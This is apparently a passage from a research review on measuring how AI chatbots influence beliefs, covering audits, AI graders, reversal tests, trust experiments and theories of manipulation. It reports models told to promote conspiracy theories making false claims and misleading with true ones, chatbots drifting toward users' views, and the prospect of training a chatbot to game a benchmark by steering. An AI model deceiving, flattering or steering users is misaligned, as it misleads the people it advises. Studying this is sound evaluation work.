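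They had more success when they gave four language models the transcript and the first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most models.

However, the first rating alone could produce correlations of that size through regression to the mean. If ratings are equally spread out at both times and correlate at r, a prediction that uses only the first rating will correlate with the change at:

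√((1 − r)/2)

The actual changes had an SD of about 22 points. If the ratings had an SD of 25, r would be 0.61, and the formula gives 0.44. The main results don't include a prediction from the first rating alone, so we can't tell whether the models learned anything from the conversations. The models' typical errors were 20 to 22 points, and predicting the average change for everybody would have given an error of about 22.

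A better test would randomly assign people to, say, twenty versions of an adviser with different slants. Researchers could then check whether the versions with higher audit scores also had larger treatment effects. This would remove most of the noise in individual ratings and prevent users whose own questions brought out a slant from distorting the result.

### When the user moves the model

An audit that asks single questions assumes that the adviser's position does not change. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tested this assumption with 266 Americans and 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a statement opposing their view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to take the opposing side. For half of the debaters, the chatbot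 also received a personal profile.

On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalized one. These differences were not significant. The researchers also had the chatbot state its position again after the debate. The standard version had moved by 1.19 points and the personalized one by 1.48. The gap between the person and the standard chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's position moved toward the person's.

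The comparison slightly favors the humans, because they were defending their own views while the chatbot was defending a position the researchers had assigned to it. Some of the chatbot's movement may have been a return to its usual answers. Jiang and colleagues say that personalization amplified the shifts, but with about 80 people per group, a difference of 0.29 points in the chatbot's movement could easily be due to chance.

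The drift still matters for audits, because an auditor who read only the first reply would miss it. Lena's chatbot might begin with a balanced answer but endorse the care home after she describes how tired she is. If Lena then felt surer of her choice, the chatbot would have influenced her by repeating her own view.

### What a log has to contain

An auditor who wants to reconstruct such a conversation months later needs more than the last answer.

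| Item to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Companies replace models, and the new one may answer differently |
| Instructions | Anthropic found that a company's standing instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is |
| Retrieved sources | A slant may come from the web pages the system selected; OpenAI left web search out of its audit for being a separate system |
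| Memory about the user | Two people can ask the same question and get different advice |
| All messages and full replies, with times | Later answers depend on earlier ones, and an omission can't be found in an excerpt |

Saving the question and running it again won't recover the adviser's original answer. The new answer will differ by chance, the web pages may have changed, and the company may have retired the model.

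Such a log is also very intrusive. Lena's would contain her father's diagnosis, her finances and her doubts about caring for him, along with whatever the chatbot had stored from other conversations. A leak could harm her more than a slightly slanted answer would.

Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the impersonal parts (versions, instructions and settings) for everyone and full conversations only for a small random sample. About 1,800 conversations are enough to estimate a share near 5 percent to within 1 percentage point, but rare events require more. If a chatbot inserts a political message into one conversation in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such message.

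Test accounts with invented users avoid the problem, and the auditor can make their questions realistic without keeping anyone's data. For *IssueBench*, people turned real requests into templates by removing the specific issue and any slant. But invented users can only reveal behaviour that the auditor thought to provoke. Deleting sensitive conversations from a real sample also loses useful evidence. A privacy filter would remove personal stories first, and in Jiang and colleagues' debates these were among the messages most likely to shift the chatbot's position.

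### Who decides what belongs on the list?

Any reference list reflects a view of what matters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. In Wingate and colleagues' survey, many participants expected an answer to "How old is the universe?" to refer to religion, so the paper counts a reply of 13.8 billion years as an omission, though plenty of readers would call that reply complete.

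The auditor can't remove this problem but can show how much it affects the result. Suppose care-home managers draw up one list for Lena's question and a charity for family carers draws up another. If the chatbot covers more of the case for the care home on both lists, the finding doesn't depend on either group's priorities. If the two lists give opposite results, the auditor should publish both.

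Opposing groups can also overlook the same things. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system for analysing news bias that records what both a progressive and a conservative framing leave out. In coverage of Kashmir, this included independent verification of the casualty figures, though the developers tried the system on only 15 articles. AI can help to fill such gaps. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared moral considerations listed by humans and models in 100 cases chosen to favour the humans. Each side listed considerations that the other lacked, and the models listed more of them. People would still have to decide which considerations belong in a combined list.

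### Can an AI grade another AI?

Most large audits rely on AI graders, which may share the adviser's biases. OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to grade GPT-5, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Left, Right, or Center?* that nine models tended to rate news articles as centrist even when the articles were labeled left or right. A grader with the same tendency would understate any slant in the adviser's answers.

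Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 percent of pairs for even-handedness. In a similar task, human graders agreed on only 85 percent. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every pair passes. If two graders each call 90 percent of pairs even-handed, they will agree on about 82 percent by chance. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. The disagreements are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

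Potter and colleagues tried GPT-4 and Claude-3 as graders and dropped GPT-4 because it often got the direction of the slant wrong. They validated Claude-3 by having it rate what the voters had written, and its ratings correlated at 0.94 with the voters' preferences. This shows that Claude-3 could rank people from left to right, but not that it put the neutral point in the right place, because a grader that rated every text a little too far to the left would have the same correlation.

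Auditors can test graders more directly by giving them answers with known faults. They could take 200 balanced answers about care homes, delete the father's wish from half of them, and count how many deletions the grader finds. They could do the same with a consideration from the other side. A grader that finds 90 percent of one kind of deletion and 60 percent of the other is slanted, and auditors can correct for that.

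Another option is to ask users whether the adviser's answers seem slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. People from both parties can serve as graders, but they are better at noticing loaded wording than missing considerations. Many of the people who wrote with slanted assistants noticed nothing wrong.

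### If the slant moves nobody

A slanted answer may have no effect. Trump supporters hardly changed their views when they talked to Llama-3, and a reader who already knows an argument loses little when the answer leaves it out. A balanced answer can also change minds. Auditors therefore shouldn't report an audit score as a measurement of influence.

An audit can still reveal a push too small for most experiments to detect, and it can be done before a model is released and starts to influence users. If a company has promised balanced answers, a slant breaks that promise even if nobody changes their mind.

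Researchers can also use audits to choose which experiments to run. Suppose an audit shows that a chatbot usually leaves out the father's wish. Researchers could randomly give some people the original answer and others the same answer with the wish restored, then ask how strongly they favour the care home. The difference between the groups' average ratings would estimate the influence of that one omission. If the ratings had an SD of 25 points and participants gave no rating before reading the answer, the study would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

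## Does the change follow the evidence?

Audits measure which way an adviser's answers lean, and experiments measure how far people move. Neither shows whether people end up closer to the truth. For questions with a correct answer, researchers can measure that too. (Moral questions often have no agreed answer and need a different standard.)

### Accuracy gain

Suppose a neighbouring city introduced a congestion charge and its traffic fell by 20 percent. Ruth doesn't know the figure and guesses 30 percent. She then talks to one of two advisers:

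| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's first guess | 30 | 30 |
| Ruth's second guess | 22 | 38 |
| Size of the shift | 8 | 8 |
| Distance from the truth before | 10 | 10 |
| Distance from the truth after | 2 | 18 |
| Accuracy gain | +8 | −8 |

The accuracy gain is the reduction in distance from the truth. If T is the true answer and x₁ and x₂ are the first and second guesses, then:

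accuracy gain = |x₁ − T| − |x₂ − T|

The advisers moved Ruth equally far, but one corrected her and the other misled her.

Researchers have to calculate each person's distance from the truth before they average. If the true value is 20 and Omar first guesses 10 and Lena 30, their average guess is exactly right. An adviser that moves both of them to 25 makes the average guess worse, even though each of them is now 5 points from the truth instead of 10. Guesses also change by chance, so researchers still need a comparison condition to tell how much of that gain came from the adviser.

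Many studies use statements that are either true or false and ask how confident people are in them, from 0 to 100. The correct answer is 100 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If accuracy is measured by distance from the correct answer, an adviser could improve it by making people overconfident. Suppose Lena's evidence justifies 70 percent confidence. If she answers 70, her expected distance is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 points. If she answers 100, it is only 0.3 × 100 = 30. Squaring the distances solves this, because the expected squared distance is 2,100 for an answer of 70 and 3,000 for an answer of 100.

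### How far should one piece of evidence move someone?

Accuracy gain depends partly on luck, since good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. The Bayesian standard compares a person's change of mind with the change that the evidence justifies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

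Suppose the claim is that congestion charges cut traffic, and a chatbot mentions a trial in which traffic fell. If charges work, 80 percent of trials would show a fall. If they don't, 20 percent would still show one for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4.

| | Ruth | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| First belief | 20% | 80% |
| Prior odds | 0.25 | 4 |
| Posterior odds | 1 | 16 |
| Justified belief | 50% | 94% |
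| Justified change | 30 points | 14 points |

A researcher who saw only the changes might think Ruth was twice as easy to sway, though both women responded exactly as they should.

If Ruth went from 20 to 80 percent instead, she would be treating one trial as if it were two independent ones. If she went only to 25 percent, she would be ignoring most of what the trial showed. Both are errors, but the first can look like a success because, if charges do work, 80 percent is closer to the truth than 50. The error becomes visible only over many claims, when fewer than 80 percent of the things Ruth believes with 80 percent confidence turn out to be true.

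The right change also depends on how the adviser chose the evidence. Suppose the chatbot knew of ten such trials and would mention a favourable one if it found any. Even if charges don't work, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten would show a fall (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they do work, a favourable trial is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12, and Ruth should move only from 20 to 22 percent. If she assumes that the chatbot picked the trial at random, she will be misled into moving to 50 percent, even though what it told her was true.

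Researchers can rarely apply this standard to real conversations, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's argument about the moon landing. A cruder test only requires knowing which side is right.

### Arguing both sides

In a reversal test, researchers instruct the same adviser to argue for the truth with a random half of the participants and for the falsehood with the other half. The true side usually has more and better evidence, so it should move participants further if they respond to its quality. If both sides move them equally, the participants are responding to something that a false argument can also have.

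If true and false cases shift people's views equally, this suggests that people can't tell them apart during the conversation. It doesn't prove that people are irrational, because someone who believes in a study that the chatbot invented may be updating sensibly on it.

Costello and colleagues ran this test in their four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories. Each person chose the theory and first rated it between 25 and 75. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true. Each of the first three rows of the table reports a separate experiment, and the rest come from the fourth.

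| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

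The true side had no significant advantage in the first two experiments. In the first, the conspiracy side did better by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0.

This comparison is less secure than it looks because there was no group without a persuasive AI. Costello and colleagues left it out because beliefs had hardly changed in such groups before. But in the second of the *Just the Facts* experiments, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. If belief had drifted down by the same amount here, the AI's own effects in the first experiment would be 15.0 points upward and 10.7 downward, so it would have moved people clearly more toward the falsehood than toward the truth. With an equal drift upward, it would have moved them slightly more toward the truth. The drift was probably smaller than 1.4 points, since these people started near the middle of the scale, but a reversal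 test should include a comparison condition.

Large shifts were also more common towards the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. People started at 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40, but that imbalance seems too small to explain the whole difference.

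People's opinions of the AI did not help distinguish the version arguing for the conspiracy from the version debunking it. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, and considered both versions about equally unbiased. But the debunking AI received higher ratings in an analysis that pooled all four experiments, so it is unclear which version people preferred overall.

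### Corrections and an instruction to be accurate

After the conspiracy-promoting conversations, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversations. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Some of the fall may be a demand effect, because it was obvious what the researchers now wanted people to believe.

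In the third experiment the instructions required the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. (These were separate samples, so the comparison is not randomized.)

About half of that fall came from the 14.8 percent of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. These conversations, in which it often ended up arguing against the theory, lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. If the other 85.2 percent had still raised belief by 11.9 points, the overall effect would have been about 8 points. The rest of the fall, from 8 to 4.6 points, occurred because the AI was less persuasive when it did comply.

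Even so, an AI that said mostly true things increased people's belief in mostly false theories. In the first two experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. The chatbot with ten trials misled Ruth in the same way.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory and given no instruction to be accurate. It still argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied with the same instructions, so a model's makers have a lot of control over whether it can be used to mislead.

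### What people would tell others

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people likely to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the share likely to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

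The difference remained among people whose own belief had not moved toward the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

That may be a response to how disreputable a claim sounds rather than to whether it is true. In this experiment the false side was nearly always the disreputable one too, and someone might hesitate to share a true claim that sounded like a conspiracy theory. Researchers could separate these explanations by including theories that sound just as wild but turned out to be true.

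### More facts, less accuracy

On most political issues, researchers can't check whether the conclusion is true, but they can check the claims used to support it. Kobi Hackenburg and others did so in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that the three experiments had over 76,000 participants and covered 19 models and more than 700 issues. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) puts the number of participants lower, at more than 42,000, and the average shift at around 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group.

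The researchers randomly assigned the instructions that told the AI how to persuade. Instructions that led it to make more factual claims in a conversation also made it more persuasive. Random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, though, because an instruction to give more facts may also make the answers longer or more confident.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. David Rand suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

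If he is right, the false claims may be a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. Suppose an AI gives ten claims, nine of them true, and a more persuasive version gives thirty, 21 of them true. Accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, but the person hears twelve more true claims, and those alone could explain the extra persuasion. Costello and colleagues' results fit this reading. Debunking stayed effective when few of the AI's claims were false, and Gemini, which lied the most, raised belief the least of the three models that complied.

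Later work partly supports the link between facts and persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans, the number of checkable claims also predicted which humans were persuasive, and limiting the AI's output reduced its persuasiveness to the humans' level. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that instructions to use information made some models more persuasive and GPT less persuasive.

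### Advisers that are always wrong

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, so trust made them easier both to inform and to mislead. Trust improves accuracy only if people trust reliable advisers and stop trusting unreliable ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this.

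Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was right every time for some students, wrong every time for others, and right half the time for a third group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded them then, depending on whether they had learned the correct answer after each of the earlier conversations.

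| Experiment | Students learned the correct answers | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. The third experiment is the most convincing, because Jones and colleagues assigned the feedback at random and used, for each student's last conversation, the question that student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

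In the first two experiments, students were unsure about the last question, and the AI was right about it half the time. In the first experiment, the AI succeeded in 76 percent of cases when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong, which was not a significant difference. Students' average confidence on this question rose from 21 to 76 percent, while the share who had it right went from 51 to 47 percent. Measuring only the shift would have shown a large effect, but not that accuracy had failed to improve.

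Students did better on questions where they had been confident. In the first conversation of these two experiments, before the AI had a track record, it succeeded 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. Confident students may know enough to spot a bad argument. Discussion also seems to help, because in the third experiment being right gave the AI no advantage when it stated an answer without reasons. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that an AI can most easily mislead people on subjects they know little about, where they are also likely to want advice.

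The situation was somewhat artificial, because students could not look anything up and had at most five minutes. But on many political and personal questions, feedback comes late or never. For example, someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a friendship won't find out how the alternative would have gone.

### Does being persuaded show that the adviser was right?

The likelihood ratio also applies to persuasion. If an observer knows only that an adviser contradicted someone and persuaded them, the ratio is the adviser's success rate when right divided by its success rate when wrong. The table includes Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which either GPT-5 or another participant tried to persuade people, and people received feedback.

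| Persuader | Success when right | Success when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the persuader was right, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with unsure students (first experiment) | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 48% |
| AI, with confident people (fourth experiment) | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Human, with confident people (fourth experiment) | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

The AI's success in persuading someone was almost no evidence of whether it was right. A human's success was somewhat stronger evidence, but the difference between the AI and the humans in how much being right helped them persuade was not significant.

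So when a company reports that its chatbot changed many people's minds, this is weak evidence that they were responding to the truth. People may still have become more accurate, because that also depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose it argues for the truth on a share t of all questions, and moves people who start at 50 by s points whichever side it takes. Then:

average accuracy gain = s × (2t − 1)

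With s = 12, an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time brings people 9.6 points closer to the truth on average, even if they can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones. An adviser that is right half the time brings them no closer on average.

Advisers that haven't been told to mislead seem to do fairly well. In Luettgau and colleagues' trials, chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as web search did. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested popular chatbots on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test covered only the answers, not what readers came to believe.

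The user has little control over t. A company can lower it with a new model or a new instruction. When Jones and colleagues' students had no feedback, they kept trusting an AI that was wrong every time.

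## When is influence legitimate if there is no agreed right answer?

Lena still has to decide whether her father should move into a care home or live with her. Reasonable people would choose differently, so researchers can judge a chatbot's influence on her by how it changed her mind, but not by whether it brought her closer to a correct answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that undermines a person's reasoning. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and each of their main accounts suggests something different to measure.

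### Bypassing reason

On one common account, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's ability to weigh their options and act on the result. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who wants a 90-year-old patient to turn down a treatment that 90 percent of patients survive. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent do not survive. She refuses the treatment, though she would have insisted on it if he had told her instead that 90 percent survive.

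Researchers can test for this kind of influence by giving everyone the same facts but randomly assigning each person one of two descriptions of them. If the two groups choose differently, the facts can't explain the difference.

But Gorin rejects the account because he thinks people can manipulate others with good arguments alone. In his example, Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence in the hope that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. A grader who read only the arguments might find nothing wrong with them, because the problem is James's aim.

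The account can also rule out too much. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell people nothing new and work mainly through their feelings, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that they are not obviously manipulative.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. For example, when Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, which is true but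 irrelevant to the decision, so that she will be too anxious to resist.

Researchers can check whether an adviser leaves people with false beliefs. They can also look for shifts in attention by asking people beforehand which considerations should matter most, then asking them afterwards to explain their choice. If Lena first says that her father's wish should count heavily but later leaves it out of her explanation, the conversation may have drawn her attention away from it.

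Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own ideals. By that standard, a racist who sincerely thinks people ought to be afraid is not manipulating the people he frightens, though Noggle condemns him for his racism. Many people would say he is also manipulating them.

The account is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Hidden instructions can reveal what a company or campaign intended, but nobody may have intended a slant that emerged during training. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate influence in such cases. Some philosophers use objective ideals instead, which avoids this problem. But then someone has to decide which considerations are relevant and which emotions are appropriate, and people who disagree about care homes may disagree about that too.

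### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Asking people whether they noticed a slant tests only the first half of this definition. To test the second half, researchers could give a random group the chatbot's instructions and a list of relevant considerations, and ask them to look for a slant. If most of them found it within a few minutes, it was not well hidden.

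Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. A guilt trip, for example, can work even when its target knows what is going on. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, makes a similar point with a 1964 election advertisement in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite the advertisement as manipulation, but its appeal to fear is quite open. Unnoticed influence can also be innocent, as when a nurse assists in an operation while the patient pays no attention.

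Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In a later version of his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. This account fits chatbots better than one that requires an intention to mislead. A company that trained a chatbot to keep users talking, and never checked whether it gave them good reasons for what it recommended, would be careless even if it meant no harm. Auditors could look for carelessness in the company's records of its pre-release tests.

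### Pressure

Manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug will upset him or her. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. A chatbot could exert similar pressure by sounding disappointed, or by returning to a subject after the user has dropped it. Researchers can count such messages, ask people how hard it felt to disagree, and compare what people tell the chatbot with what they say in private.

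Under this account, the doctor who quoted the death rate would not count as manipulating his patient, because he applied no pressure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation.

In a 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, a definition meant to cover both trickery and pressure. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in against one's better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He sees manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on features such as how hidden the influence is and whether it exploits a person's vulnerabilities. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that worries people and asking whether it is a problem matters more than agreeing on a definition.

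Barnhill's approach is the easiest to turn into measurements. Shen and colleagues begin to do this with a taxonomy that includes how well an adviser conceals its influence, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. Reporting such features separately is more informative than giving a single manipulation score, because two people could agree that a chatbot hid its aim but disagree about whether that makes it manipulative.

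### A benchmark built on deliberation

Another approach is to compare the adviser's influence with the results of a process that most people accept as a fair way to change minds. Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again.

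The benchmark, DeliberationBench, uses 65 proposals from four American polls:

| Deliberative poll | Participants | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits, 2019 | 523 | 9 |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 |
| Democratic reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 |
| How AI chatbots should behave, 2023 | 393 | 36 |

In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Three quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The models discussing policy had no instructions except to keep their name and maker secret. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of people said afterwards that the chatbot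 had changed their views.

For each proposal, the team compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, the association was not significant in either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic produced the association. This is plausible, but the travel group was a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. Testing directly whether the association differed between the two groups would provide stronger evidence.

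The polls brought people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 points for American policy and 0.10 for chatbots, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the AI conversations (0.03 points). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than citizens with opposing views to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

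The models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference was not significant after correcting for running 12 tests. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of quality. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences on individual topics.

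### Does a similar direction make the influence good?

Hewitt and colleagues reason that people in a deliberative poll change their minds mainly because they learn more and recognize good reasons. If an AI shifts views in similar ways, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable too. The inference has several weak points, most of which they discuss.

The first is statistical. A correlation stays the same if the chatbot adds a constant push to every proposal, as in this invented example:

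| Proposal | Average change in the poll | Average change after the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| B | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| D | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The correlation is 1 even though the chatbot raises support for C and D and deliberation lowered it. It would also be 1 if the chatbot moved people ten times as far as the poll did. Researchers should therefore also report how often the two shifts go in the same direction and how large they are, because the p-values don't show either.

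A chatbot that invented evidence for a proposal could shift people's views in the same direction as an honest debate. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could push people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

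The polls have their own biases. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no one can make this choice neutrally. If the briefing writers and the models relied on similar sources, both could lean the same way, and the models would score well for sharing that bias. The comparison also assumes that another random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in much the same way. Polls also go out of date, and the team left out immigration and other issues because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

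The chatbot may be right to differ, for example if it gives people an important fact that the briefing materials left out. Hewitt and colleagues say it would be wrong to penalize a model for this, and recommend investigating large differences one by one.

A company could also train its chatbot to reproduce the poll results. The chatbot might get a high score most easily by learning which proposals gained support and arguing for them, which would be steering. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that developers should not optimize for the benchmark and that a correlation of 1 is not the goal, but they consider a zero or negative correlation a cause for concern. The benchmark is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out.

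Even if the measure is used only as a warning, it needs new data. Polls held after a model's training would be harder to train for, but they are expensive. The team hopes to test new models on simulated users and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation finds something unusual. If the simulation missed a new kind of influence, the team would not run the experiment that could have found it.

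### Would the person endorse the change?

Deliberative polls show how a group's views change, but a person may care more about whether their own change of mind was legitimate. One way to check is to tell them how the change came about and ask whether they stand by it. Lena could read the chatbot's instructions and a list of what it left out, then rate the care home again.

A person who has been steered may approve of it afterwards. Gorin retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean wants an academic named Beth to work harder. Psychologists brainwash her, replacing the values that held her back with new ones. If Beth learned what had happened, she might well be pleased, because she would judge it by her new values. An adviser that made Lena care more about her career could win her approval in the same way. She may also defend the change simply because she has already signed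 the contract with the care home.

An adviser may change the values people use to judge its influence. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people before the conversation which kinds of influence they would accept. They can also describe the adviser's methods to a comparison group, whose values it has not affected, and ask whether they approve. If 80 percent of advised people approve of the methods but only 30 percent of the comparison group do, the adviser may have caused some of the approval.

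A person's disapproval doesn't prove that the influence was illegitimate either. Someone who learns that a chatbot had instructions to persuade them may be angry and return to their old view, even if good arguments had changed their mind.

### Can they state the other side's case?

Good advice on a disputed question should usually leave people with a better understanding of the view they reject. Researchers can test this by asking people to write, without AI help, the best case for the opposing side before and after the conversation. People who hold that view then judge how well each text represents it, without knowing when the author wrote it or which group the author was in.

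Politeness is less likely to distort this test than a rating scale, because people have to know the arguments to pass. But an adviser can teach both sides accurately and still push people toward one, for example by frightening them. People can also have good reasons for a view without being able to state the case against it, as when someone rejects the idea of a flat earth without having studied the arguments for it.

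### Do the reasons account for the shift?

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Leaving out "deliberately" makes the idea easier to test on chatbots. Researchers can give a random group the adviser's reasons on a page, without the conversation or any loaded wording. If the adviser shifts views by 8 points and the page shifts them by 3, the reasons alone account for only 3 of the 8 points.

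The other 5 points are not necessarily steering, because a conversation may help people understand the reasons. Researchers could check this by testing how well each group understood the reasons.

In the second step, another group talks to the same adviser, which now also gives the reasons it had left out. A one-sided selection of reasons can pass the first step, since people may respond sensibly to the reasons they see. If most of the shift disappears in this second group, the original reasons did not justify it.

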